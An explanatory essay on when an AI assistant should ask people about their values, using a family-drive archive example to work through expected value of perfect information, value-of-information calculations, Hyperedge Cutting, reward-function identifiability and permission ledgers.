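# When an AI should ask people about their values: decision-relevant uncertainty and the value of information

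## The problem of deciding when to ask

An AI system that acts for people seldom knows everything they want. Their instructions and examples don't cover every case, and they have often not thought about the case at hand. When unsure, the system can act on its best guess, ask someone, or wait. How to choose among these options is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of the mathematics for it comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. Combining the two fields gives the view that uncertainty about people's values matters only when plausible accounts of those values imply different best actions, and that a question is worth asking when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

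Always asking fails because people stop answering. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what to value from outcomes its programmers have rated. It asks them about wind patterns for a week, then about elevation for another week. By the time it asks whether the people in those outcomes need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. Any human would ask about brains first, but the ratings give the system no reason to do so.

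Never asking fails too, and Soares uses the same imaginary system to show how. Suppose the programmers give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of suffering. The simplest rule that fits these ratings may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and a powerful system following that rule might build animatronic puppets. The programmers could easily have left out a low-rated example of such a puppet because it seemed too obvious to include. These are thought experiments about very capable machines, but an AI on a household computer could fail in either way.

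### The archive example

A family asks an assistant to free space on a shared drive. The assistant can delete a folder of old files, move them to cold storage (a cheap, slow archive outside the drive), or leave them where they are. It does not know what the family cares about besides space, and it considers three value hypotheses. A value hypothesis is an account of what the people concerned want that is precise enough to score every available action. The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to these hypotheses, and its hypothesis set contains every hypothesis with nonzero probability. The numbers below are invented.

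| Value hypothesis | Probability | Delete | Move to cold storage | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: only space matters | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| H2: records matter | 0.2 | −40 | 8 | 0 |
| H3: privacy matters | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |

Under H1, deletion is slightly better than storage because it frees the space permanently. Under H2, the folder holds papers that the family would badly miss. Under H3, the family would prefer the old letters gone, so keeping a copy in someone else's archive is only slightly better than leaving the drive full.

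The last row gives each action's expected utility, which is the average of its scores under the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. For deletion this is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = 0. For cold storage it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. An assistant that does not ask should therefore move the files to cold storage.

This differs from acting on the most probable hypothesis. An assistant that did that would delete the folder and usually be right, because deletion is the best action under both H1 and H3, which together have a probability of 0.8. But there is a 0.2 probability that deletion causes a loss, and the loss is large enough that deletion does no better on average than leaving the drive alone. This calculation assumes that ten points under H1 are worth as much as ten points under H2, which is contestable.

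Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A reward function is a value hypothesis written as a number for each state or outcome. The reward function for H2 would assign −40 to any outcome in which the only copy of the records is gone, whichever action led there. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "move whatever nobody has opened for five years and leave the rest". An assistant working through a whole drive chooses a policy rather than a single action, and the policy can include questions, such as "ask before touching scanned documents and move everything else".

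### Paying for information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) analyzes choices under uncertainty when the decision maker can first run an experiment or take a sample. The analysis starts from the possible acts, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and their possible outcomes, a utility for each combination, and a set of probabilities. It separates terminal analysis, which is choosing an act once the evidence is in, from preposterior analysis, which is choosing an experiment beforehand. To evaluate an experiment, one finds the best act for each possible outcome and averages the resulting utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Acting at once counts as a "null" experiment, so gathering no evidence is evaluated in the same way as the other options.

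In this scheme, a question to a person is the experiment, the answer is its outcome, and the true value hypothesis is the state of the world. Raiffa and Schlaifer take the decision maker's preferences as given and place the uncertainty in the outside world, such as in the demand for a product. In the archive example, the preferences are themselves the unknown state. The calculation is the same, since it needs only a number for each pair of act and state. However, sales figures eventually show what demand was, while no record will show whether −40 was the right score for losing the family's papers.

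Much of the book concerns the case in which total utility equals the utility of the final act minus the cost of sampling. Both must be measured in the same unit, but it need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that it could be patients cured or hours of research. The assistant would have to measure a minute of the family's attention and the loss of a folder on the same scale.

They also define opportunity loss, or regret, as how much worse an act is than the best act for the true state. Moving the files has a regret of 2 under H1, 0 under H2 and 8 under H3. Deleting them has a regret of 0, 48 and 0. The act with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected utility, and the expected regret of acting at once is an upper limit on what any question can be worth. Regret is also often easier to estimate than utility. In their inventory case, a manager may be unable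 to trace how much of the firm's overheads belongs to a particular order, but can still work out how much worse one stock level is than another. Similarly, a family might struggle to say how good a tidy archive is, but easily say how much worse it would be to lose the papers.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) criticized the mathematical theory of communication for measuring information by probabilities alone. Such a measure leaves out consequences, so it cannot show what information is worth to someone making a decision. For example, a shareholder who will sell whatever the tip-off turns out to be gains nothing by hearing it before selling.

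All of this assumes that someone has already drawn up the lists. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that any analysis begins with an intuitive selection of the courses of action that deserve a closer look, and that formal methods belong only in the parts of the problem where they are useful. They relied on a human manager for that intuition. Half a century later, alignment researchers worried about a learner with only one idea on its list.

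### Inductive ambiguity and the tank classifier

They usually explained the worry with a fable. An army wants a neural network that can spot tanks in photographs. The network learns to separate pictures with tanks from pictures without them, making no errors even on some held back from its training, but then fails on new ones. The photographers had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness.

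The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions from 1992 onwards, found no primary source for it. In different versions, the network picks up on clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. The essay traces the tale to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, and argues that it exaggerates a real but lesser problem. Versions differ even within MIRI. In Soares's, the tanks are hidden in a wood. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites the same 1992 source but has the network telling Soviet tanks from American ones. It also includes a story from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich about his own laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a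 classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Even as a fable, the tank story is useful for thinking about what a better learner would have done. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* points out that a person looking through the photographs might notice several ideas that someone could be trying to convey (tanks, sunshine, bright pictures) and ask which one was meant. Examples that fit more than one concept contain an inductive ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues set the task of finding such ambiguities automatically and "querying the user only when necessary". MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, gives a milder example, in which a classifier's training pictures show only house cats and dogs and so don't establish whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

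Computer scientists already had methods for choosing which examples a person should label, known as active learning, but Arbital explains why these might not solve the problem. In its version of the tank story, the tanks stood in the sunshine. Suppose the learner is using brightness as the concept and needs to find the exact boundary. It can do this efficiently by generating fields of random pixels at middling levels of light and asking the user about each one. The user sees no tank and answers no every time, so the learner comes to count only very bright pictures as tanks. The answers were true and the questions were well chosen for finding the boundary, but they only made the boundary of the wrong concept more exact.

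The same problem can arise in the archive example. An assistant whose only hypothesis is H1 might ask whether a four-megabyte file is big enough to delete, then ask about a three-megabyte one. It could keep asking until it knew the family's size threshold to the nearest kilobyte, and still not learn that anyone wanted the records.

The two kinds of inquiry differ more in the number of ideas under consideration than in technique. Taylor and colleagues note that, in the version of the story with Soviet and American tanks, an active learner that holds both the "tank type" and the "brightness" hypotheses would look for a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and one label would rule out the brightness hypothesis. The hard part is coming up with the second hypothesis. Arbital sketches ways a system might find one, such as blocking the concept it has already learned and checking whether it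 can learn a different one from the same data, but reports no results for them.

One commenter on that article disputes the diagnosis, arguing that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about the two ways of sorting a new picture, so the difficulty lies in motivation, not inductive ability. Another replies that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot assume that this prediction problem is already solved. The first commenter's objection is stronger for a system trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably doesn't need to be told that brains matter more than breezes. It is weaker in the case of the family's drive. General knowledge of people will tell the assistant that some families keep everything and others would be glad to be rid of the letters, but not which kind of family this is.

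Taylor and colleagues single out "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, as a partial answer. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. If these agree about a new example to within a set tolerance, it answers. Otherwise it outputs "don't know" and a person supplies the label. MIRI describes this as a game that the learner loses if any answer is off by more than the tolerance. The learner must also limit how often it outputs "don't know". It can win with high probability when the hypothesis set contains the truth and is either small and finite or a simple linear family with few dimensions. Taylor concedes in the talk that it is unrealistic to assume the set contains the truth.

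A KWIK learner asks when its hypotheses disagree about a label, and decision analysts would object to that rule. If H1 and H3 were the only hypotheses about the archive, cold storage would score 8 under one and 2 under the other. A learner that had to get the scores right would need to ask, but the assistant would not, because deletion ranks first under both hypotheses.

### Uncertainty about facts, and things that are merely new

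Much of what the assistant does not know has nothing to do with values. For example, it may not know whether a second copy of the folder exists, but it can search the family's other disks to find out. The −40 under H2 applies only if deletion destroys the only copy. If there is a backup, the same action may be best under every value hypothesis, and the assistant would not need to ask the family. Some questions concern both facts and values. "Do you ever open these?" asks for a fact, but the answer is also evidence about what the family cares about. It therefore counts as a question about values, which here means any request to a person whose answer bears on their values.

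Novelty is also a separate matter, although it often serves as the signal to stop and ask. Taylor and colleagues regard inductive ambiguity as nearly the same technical challenge as "robustness to distributional change", the problem of behaving well on data unlike the training data. One standard remedy for that problem is to detect the novelty and consult a human. As a rule for when to ask about values, this remedy prompts some unnecessary questions and misses some necessary ones. Suppose the drive contains photographs in a file format that the assistant has never met. If every hypothesis implies handling them like other photographs, the format raises only the technical question of whether the archive can store it. Old bank letters may be the most familiar files on the drive, yet H2 and H3 may still imply different ways of handling them.

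However, novelty can be a sign that the hypothesis set is too small. Three hypotheses may have the same implications for the new format only because whoever wrote them was thinking of photographs, and the files may be recordings of a grandmother's voice.

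## Testing whether value uncertainty affects the decision

Before an assistant asks about people's values, it should check whether its uncertainty could change what it does. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) provides a test. It is the average improvement in the decision from learning the true value hypothesis for certain before acting, so no answer about values can improve the decision by more. For a finite list of hypotheses h with probabilities p(h), and a finite list of actions a with scores U(a, h), the definition is

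EVPI = Σₕ p(h) × maxₐ U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ p(h) × U(a, h).

The first term is the assistant's expected score if it learns h and then picks the best action. The second is its highest expected score if it must pick an action without learning h. In the archive example, an assistant that learned h would delete the folder under H1 or H3 and move it under H2, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.6. An assistant that didn't learn h would move the folder, for an expected score of 6.8. The EVPI is 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8.

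### When perfect information is worth nothing

EVPI is zero exactly when one action is optimal under every hypothesis with positive probability. The proof uses each action's expected regret, which is the first term of the formula minus the action's expected score. The EVPI is therefore the lowest expected regret of any action. In the archive example, the expected regret is 2.8 for moving the files and 9.6 for deleting or leaving them, so the EVPI is 2.8.

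The EVPI is zero exactly when some action is optimal under every hypothesis that has positive probability. If the EVPI is zero, some action has an expected regret of zero. Since regret is never negative, that action has zero regret under every hypothesis with positive probability, so it is optimal under all of them. Conversely, if an action is optimal under all of them, its expected regret is zero, and so is the EVPI.

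Deletion is best under both H1 and H3, so the assistant doesn't need to distinguish them. If it learned only whether H2 is true, it would move the files if so (probability 0.2) and delete them if not (probability 0.8). Its expected score would be 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, the same as if it learned exactly which hypothesis is true. Decision-relevant ambiguity is uncertainty between hypotheses that share no single best action, and here it exists only between H2 and the other two.

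Testing whether the EVPI is zero takes less information than calculating the figure of 2.8. The test depends on which hypotheses have positive probability, not on how probable they are. It also doesn't depend on whether ten points under H1 are worth as much as ten points under H2, because multiplying every score under H2 by five leaves the best action under H2 unchanged. When the EVPI isn't zero, its size depends heavily on both the probabilities and the relative worth of points under each hypothesis.

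However, a system that gives some probability to many hypotheses will seldom find an EVPI of exactly zero, since a single far-fetched hypothesis with a different best action makes it positive. A positive EVPI shows only that some answer could help. Deciding whether a particular question is worth asking requires a further calculation, covered in the next section. A less demanding test would accept actions that are good enough rather than best.

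### Decision regions and the stopping rule

A decision region is the set of hypotheses under which a given action is best, or good enough. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses these regions to decide when to stop testing. A system keeps running tests until all the hypotheses that fit the results lie in one region, then takes that region's action, even if it still doesn't know which hypothesis is true. The tests include medical examinations, a robot's probing touches, and questions to people.

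If the assistant accepts only the best action, the region for deletion contains H1 and H3, the region for cold storage contains only H2, and the region for leaving the files is empty. Now suppose that the family would tolerate a shortfall of 2. Under H1, moving the files to cold storage scores 8 and deleting them scores 10, so moving them is now acceptable under H1 as well as H2, and the two regions overlap at H1. The assistant can stop as soon as it has ruled out either H2, in which case it can delete the folder, or H3, in which case it can move it. Under the stricter standard, ruling out H3 would not have been enough.

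Checking hypotheses two at a time can give the wrong result when regions overlap. For example, with three hypotheses and three actions, each action might be acceptable under a different pair of hypotheses. Every pair then shares an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable under all three.

Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting (HEC), therefore works with larger combinations:

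1. It merges hypotheses that belong to exactly the same regions into groups, since telling them apart cannot affect the choice.
2. It lists every combination of k groups that no single region contains. Such a combination is called a hyperedge, and the same group may appear in it more than once. The number k is one more than the largest number of regions that share a hypothesis, or one more than the largest number of groups in a region, whichever is smaller.
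3. It gives each hyperedge a weight, which is the product of its groups' probabilities.
4. It runs the test that will remove the most weight on average, deletes the hypotheses that the result rules out, and repeats until no hyperedge is left.

Javdani and colleagues prove that no hyperedges remain if and only if the surviving hypotheses all lie in one region. For the archive with a tolerance of 2, k is 3 and there are three hyperedges: {H1, H2, H3}, with weight 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and {H2, H2, H3} and {H2, H3, H3}, with weight 0.008 each. All three contain both H2 and H3, so an answer that rules out either hypothesis removes them all. An answer that rules out only H1 leaves 0.016 of the original total weight of 0.04, so the assistant has to keep asking.

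### How close the algorithm comes to the best possible

HEC is a greedy algorithm. It picks the test that looks best next without planning the whole sequence, since finding the best sequence is intractable in general. Javdani and colleagues prove that a given test never becomes more useful, on average, as other results come in. From this property, called adaptive submodularity, they derive that HEC's expected number of tests is at most (k ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the smallest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand hypotheses to about 14 for a million.

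The derivation relied on a general theorem about greedy algorithms that Golovin and Krause published in 2011, whose proof contained an error. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), Golovin and Krause posted a revised version in 2017 in which the factor is squared. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) uses a different proof that removes the square but introduces a constant factor. It shows that the greedy rule's cost is at most 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) times the optimum, where Q is the total to be achieved and η is the smallest amount that can remain before that total is reached. For HEC, Q is the total weight of the hyperedges, which is at most 1, and η is at least p_min^k. The resulting bound is four times the one Javdani and colleagues claimed.

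For the archive, this raises the factor from about 5.8 to about 23, and neither figure is informative about a problem that one question can settle. The bound is useful because it shows that greedy questioning doesn't fall hopelessly behind as the list of hypotheses gets longer. A much better guarantee is unlikely, because even when regions don't overlap, no fast algorithm can beat a logarithmic factor by more than a constant unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

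In their main experiment, Javdani and colleagues simulated a person looking for something to watch. They took 1,682 films from the MovieLens data set, placed them in a ten-dimensional space using 943 users' ratings, and grouped them into clusters. Each film belonged to its nearest two clusters, or up to four in some trials, and each cluster was a decision region. They drew one film at random as the target. In each test, the simulated user saw two films and picked the one closer to the target. The search ended when all the films consistent with the user's answers lay in one cluster.

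The three comparison methods chose their questions differently. One tried to eliminate as much probability as possible, as if the exact film mattered. Another assigned each film to only one of its clusters, so that regions no longer overlapped. Both used HEC's stopping rule, so any difference from HEC came from the choice of questions. The third picked the question with the highest value of information, looking only one question ahead.

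| Method | Average questions: 8 regions, each film in 2 | Average questions: 12 regions, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HEC | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Regions treated as separate | 8 | 6.4 |
| Eliminating the most probability | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Value of information, one question ahead | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The same researchers also simulated a robot arm that had to press the button on a microwave oven without knowing exactly where the oven was. The robot began with 2,000 possible positions for the oven and could feel its way forward until it touched something. HEC again beat the methods that ignored overlap, but one-step value of information did as well as HEC, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. The evidence for HEC's advantage over one-step value of information therefore comes from the film search, where the system needed a longer series of questions and the answers were never wrong.

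HEC's running time grows exponentially with k. On the film data with 12 regions, it took 0.026 seconds when k was 2, 2.5 seconds when k was 4, and up to two minutes when k was 5. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan, 2016) gives a method that avoids this exponential growth. If there are m hypotheses, each region contains at most d of them, and each hypothesis is in at most r regions, the method's expected cost is within a factor of order log m + min(d, r log d) of the optimum. The bound no longer depends on p_min, which can be extremely small even when there are few hypotheses.

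The method has two phases. It first ignores the regions and asks questions until at most d hypotheses remain. This is wasteful by at most a factor of order log m, because any method that finishes inside a region also ends with at most d hypotheses. It then looks for a suitable region among the survivors. One way is to repeatedly ask the least burdensome question that splits them. Another is to give each hypothesis a progress score. For every region containing the hypothesis, the method calculates the fraction of hypotheses outside that region that the answers have not yet excluded. It multiplies these fractions together and subtracts the result from 1. The score reaches 1 as soon as the answers have excluded everything outside any one of the regions, so settling on one acceptable action is enough.

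The stopping rule counts every hypothesis that remains possible, however improbable, and faster computation wouldn't fix this weakness. Suppose H3 had a probability of 0.001, with H1 at 0.799 and H2 at 0.2. Moving the files would be acceptable under H1 and H2, and the risk from H3 would add only 0.001 × 8 = 0.008 to the expected regret. The rule would still require another question to exclude H3. It also assumes that each hypothesis fixes the answer to every question, so that one answer can exclude a hypothesis for good. But people misread questions and change their minds, so their answers often make a hypothesis less probable without ever ruling it out.

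### Reward functions that lead to the same policy

The same reasoning applies to systems that learn a reward function from people's behaviour or choices. Many reward functions usually fit such data equally well, even when the amount of data is unlimited. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that this ambiguity is harmless if reward functions that would produce the same data always lead to the same result in use, such as the same optimal policy.

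Potential shaping, known since 1999, is a simple case. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. A new reward function could add 9 points to the old one when the assistant enters the state "folder checked", and subtract 1 for each step it waits there and 10 when it leaves. If the assistant leaves at the next step, the penalty counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the bonus. The changes also cancel if it waits before leaving. The new reward function looks quite different from the old one but ranks all plans from the starting state in the same order.

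Skalse and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for an old and a new reward function to have the same optimal policies in a given environment. There must be a way to assign each state a value so that, for every action, the expected new reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state equals the current state's value if the action was optimal under the old rewards, and is lower otherwise. The assigned values are then the states' true values under the new rewards, and the same actions achieve them.

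They conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy, provided that the data are unlimited, the environment stays the same and the system has a correct model of how people produce the data. The main exception is comparisons that people make without any errors. These can be less informative than comparisons with errors if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, because the error rate then shows how far apart the options are. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the options. For example, an assistant might know for certain that the family prefers a tidy drive to a cluttered one, and a cluttered drive to losing its records, but still be unable to tell whether a tidy drive is worth a one-in-ten risk of losing the records.

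This condition is stricter than an EVPI of zero. Suppose deletion and cold storage tie for best under one reward function, while only deletion is best under another. Deletion is best under both, so a system that considers both can delete the folder and lose nothing. But many reward-learning systems settle on a single reward function that fits the data. If such a system settled on the one with the tie, it might move the files to cold storage, which would be a mistake under the other. A system that discards its uncertainty before choosing is guaranteed to avoid this mistake only if the reward functions share all their best policies, not just one.

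### New options can make old uncertainty matter

One objection to the central claim is that an uncertainty's relevance depends on which actions are available to the assistant. Suppose the assistant could also sell the disks unwiped, with scores of 14 under H1, −40 under H2 and −60 under H3. The expected score of selling is −11.6, so an assistant that doesn't ask will still move the files. But selling is now the best action under H1, so the expected best score rises to 0.6 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, and the EVPI from 2.8 to 5.2.

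The option to sell also makes the difference between H1 and H3 matter. If the family said it didn't need the records, the remaining probabilities would be 0.75 for H1 and 0.25 for H3. Without the option to sell, deletion would be best under both, so the EVPI would be zero. With that option, an assistant that knew which was true would sell under H1 and delete under H3. Its expected score would be 13, compared with 10 for deleting in both cases, so learning which is true would be worth up to 3 points.

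A new option can also remove the need to ask. Suppose the family owned a spare encrypted disk, and moving the folder there scored 10, 8 and 10. In the original example, this option would match the best score under every hypothesis, so the EVPI would fall to zero. Looking for such an option may take less effort than asking the family what it cares about.

Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function learned in one environment can be badly wrong in another. Suppose that, where the assistant learns, deleting a folder leaves a recoverable copy half the time. One reward function gives deletion 10 points whether or not the copy survives. Another gives 60 if it survives and −40 if it doesn't. Both average 10, so data that depend only on expected reward can't distinguish them. On a drive with no backups, however, the first gives deletion 10 and the second gives it −40. Skalse and colleagues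 prove that, wherever the effects of actions change in this way, reward functions that matched perfectly before can assign any expected reward at all. The result assumes that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, as they do when people care whether the only copy of a folder survives.

The claim still holds despite this objection, but only for a particular set of actions with particular consequences. A system has to repeat the test when it gains a new tool or moves to a new setting, because a question about values that was irrelevant before may now affect its decision. The test also covers only the hypotheses included in it, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can be zero even when an omitted hypothesis would change the decision. A later section discusses this problem.

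### Answers that are useful later

Another objection is that an answer can be useless for today's decision but valuable for a later one. Suppose the assistant has ruled out H2 and is about to delete the folder. Whether the family cares about privacy doesn't affect that decision. But if there is an even chance that the family will replace the disks next month, and the assistant will then be able to sell the old ones unwiped, asking now could prevent a mistake. If we treat next month's choice as one between the sale and simple deletion, and the assistant will have no other chance to ask, the figures above make the answer worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points.

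The theorem can cover this case if each "action" is a whole policy that specifies what to do now and later. The EVPI is then zero only if a single policy is optimal under both H1 and H3, and none is, because the best policies differ over the sale. So the objection is valid against a test that covers only the next action.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that offer help without waiting for an instruction, includes the later benefits in its formula for the value of a question. For each possible answer, the formula adds the immediate effect of asking to the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on, then averages over the answers. The value of staying silent also includes the chance to observe more and step in later. That chance matters here because an assistant that can ask about privacy next month gains little by asking today.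 In the meantime, it might learn about the family's views from something else, or the family might keep its disks.

### Asking for permission

Sometimes a system owes it to people to ask permission even when it can predict their answer. The folder belongs to the family, so an assistant needs their permission to delete it, even if it correctly predicts that they would be glad to have it gone. A test based on uncertainty about values would give the assistant no reason to ask.

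Tang and colleagues deal with this by having the system keep two records. One, the belief, contains its probabilities about people's goals, their needs and whether they mind an interruption, and any evidence can change it. The other, a permission ledger, records what the system may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can change the ledger. If the family didn't complain the last time the assistant deleted something, that may be good evidence that they don't mind, but neither that evidence nor a confident prediction that they would agree adds anything to the ledger.

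The system may choose only from actions that the ledger allows and that pass a separate limit on the probability of severe harm. When it lacks authorization for an action that changes something outside itself, it can still ask for permission. Suppose the assistant knows that H2 is false but has permission only to move files. Moving them scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, and deleting them would score 10 under either remaining hypothesis. Learning more about the family's values would be worth nothing. But if the family would agree to deletion with probability 0.9, asking for permission is worth 0.9 × (10 − 6.5) = 3.15 points before subtracting the burden of asking, because agreement would allow the assistant to delete the files.

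One could account for permission within the table of scores by subtracting points for acting without it. With a penalty of 5, unauthorized deletion would score 5, and the assistant would prefer to move the files. But if deletion were worth 12, it would score 7 after the penalty, and the assistant would delete the files without permission. Tang and colleagues make authorization a fixed constraint because a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty. The drawback is that the assistant must sometimes pass up a real benefit because nobody is available to give permission.

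Their account also shows where the theorem stops applying. They note that the value of information cannot be positive if an answer changes neither the belief, nor the authorization, nor the value of later actions. EVPI, as defined here, measures only what a change in belief would do for one decision. They add that asking can have an immediate effect, whatever the answer, through politeness or the relationship between the people and the system. An EVPI of zero therefore means that learning more about people's values would not improve the present choice, but the assistant may still need to ask before acting.

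The framework doesn't specify which actions need permission, and a badly chosen ledger would make people lose interest, as the programmers did. If the family had to approve every file, it would soon approve them all without reading them. Because a ledger entry can cover a type of action for a period of time, the family could agree once that the assistant may delete exact duplicates until the end of the year, and withdraw that permission if problems arose.

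## Calculating what a question is worth

The EVPI is the upper limit on the value of asking, but a real question usually reveals only part of what a family wants. The assistant therefore has to calculate the value of information (VoI) of each question it could ask, meaning how much better it expects its decision to be if it hears the answer before acting.

### The procedure

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies Raiffa and Schlaifer's method for experiments to AI agents that talk to users. Let q be a question and r a possible reply. As before, p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and U(a, h) is the score of action a under h.

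1. List the possible replies to q. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions keep this list short.
2. For each hypothesis, estimate p(r | q, h), the probability that the person would give reply r if h were true. The overall probability of the reply is p(r | q) = Σₕ p(h) × p(r | q, h).
3. For each reply, update the belief by Bayes' rule: p(h | q, r) = p(h) × p(r | q, h) / p(r | q).
4. Under each updated belief, find the action with the highest expected score.
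5. Average these highest scores, weighting each by the probability of its reply.
6. Subtract the highest expected score available without asking. The result is VoI(q).
7. Subtract c(q), the cost of asking, measured in the same units. The result is the question's net value.

Steps 1 to 6 amount to the formula

VoI(q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) × maxₐ Σₕ p(h | q, r) × U(a, h) − maxₐ Σₕ p(h) × U(a, h).

The assistant does this for every question it is considering. If the highest net value is above zero, it asks that question, updates its belief based on the reply, and starts again. Otherwise, it acts. Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the probabilities, as a later section describes.

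Researchers use the term "value of information" (VoI) differently. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), "VoI" means the average in step 5, before any subtraction. The decision is the same, because their system subtracts a penalty for asking from that average and compares the result with the value of acting at once.

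### Why a free answer never lowers expected utility

Suppose the assistant can ask "Do records matter?" and the family will answer truthfully. Let x be the probability of H2, and keep H1 three times as likely as H3. The expected score is then 10 − 50x for deletion, 6.5 + 1.5x for cold storage, and 0 for leaving the files. Plotted against x, these are three straight lines. The assistant always picks the action with the highest expected score, so its score falls along the deletion line until x reaches about 0.07, then rises along the storage line. This curve is convex, so a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it.

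Before asking, x is 0.2 and the assistant's expected score is 6.8. A "yes" would raise x to 1 and a "no" would lower it to 0. If a straight line joins the curve's two end points, its height at x = 0.2 is the expected score after the reply, the 9.6 calculated earlier. The VoI is the gap between the line and the curve at x = 0.2, which is 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8.

The same argument works for any question, because the assistant's present belief is the average of its possible beliefs after the reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. Put simply, the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking. The VoI is zero when one action is best after every reply. For example, if a vague question could only shift x to 0.1 or 0.3, the assistant would move the files either way and gain nothing from asking.

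Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. He was not the first to find it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a closely related argument about repeated bets that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar theorem in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), which was unpublished when he died in 1930.

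Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem assumes a person updates correctly and then chooses the best action, and that hearing the answer doesn't itself change what the actions are worth. His simplest counterexample is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who did it. An assistant could similarly spoil a grandmother's surprise birthday album by asking her which photographs she would like in it. If we count the spoiled surprise against asking, the answer is no longer free. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities.

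### The most informative question can be the least useful

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses. The usual measure is entropy, −Σₕ p(h) × log₂ p(h), in bits. It is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The assistant's belief about the archive has an entropy of 1.37 bits. The table compares three yes/no questions, assuming truthful answers.

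| Question | If yes | If no | Expected score after asking | VoI | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do records matter? | Move: 8 | Delete: 10 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| Does privacy matter? | Delete: 10 | Move: 8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| Is space all that matters? | Delete: 10 | Move: 5 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.97 |

"Is space all that matters?" has the highest information gain but the lowest VoI. If each hypothesis determines the answer, a yes/no question's information gain depends only on how evenly it splits the probability, and 0.6 to 0.4 is more even than 0.2 to 0.8. The VoI depends on the replies that would make the assistant delete the folder instead of moving it. A "yes" to the question about space would lead to deletion and has probability 0.6, but it raises the score only from 8 to 10. The assistant would also delete the folder after a "no" to the question about records, which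 has probability 0.8 and raises the expected score from 6.5 to 10.

The questions about records and privacy have the same information gain, yet one is worth almost twice as much as the other. Sorting by information gain can rank a question first even if it is irrelevant to the choice. If the assistant has no idea whether the family sorts its photographs by date or by place, asking yields a full bit, more than any question in the table, but doesn't help it decide what to do with the folder. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same criticism of information gain in general.

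Thresholds on uncertainty can also lead the assistant to ask questions that won't change its decision. Suppose it must keep asking until one hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.9. If the family says that records don't matter, the probability of H1 rises only to 0.75, and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. The assistant must then ask about privacy, even though it will delete the folder whatever the answer.

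The same threshold can also make the assistant act too soon. If the belief were 0.95 for H1 and 0.05 for H2, the assistant would accept H1 and delete the folder, for an expected score of 7.5. Moving the files would score 8, and asking first would give 9.9 before any deduction for asking. Applying the threshold to actions instead of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, since deletion in the original example has a 0.8 chance of being the best action but an expected score of 0.

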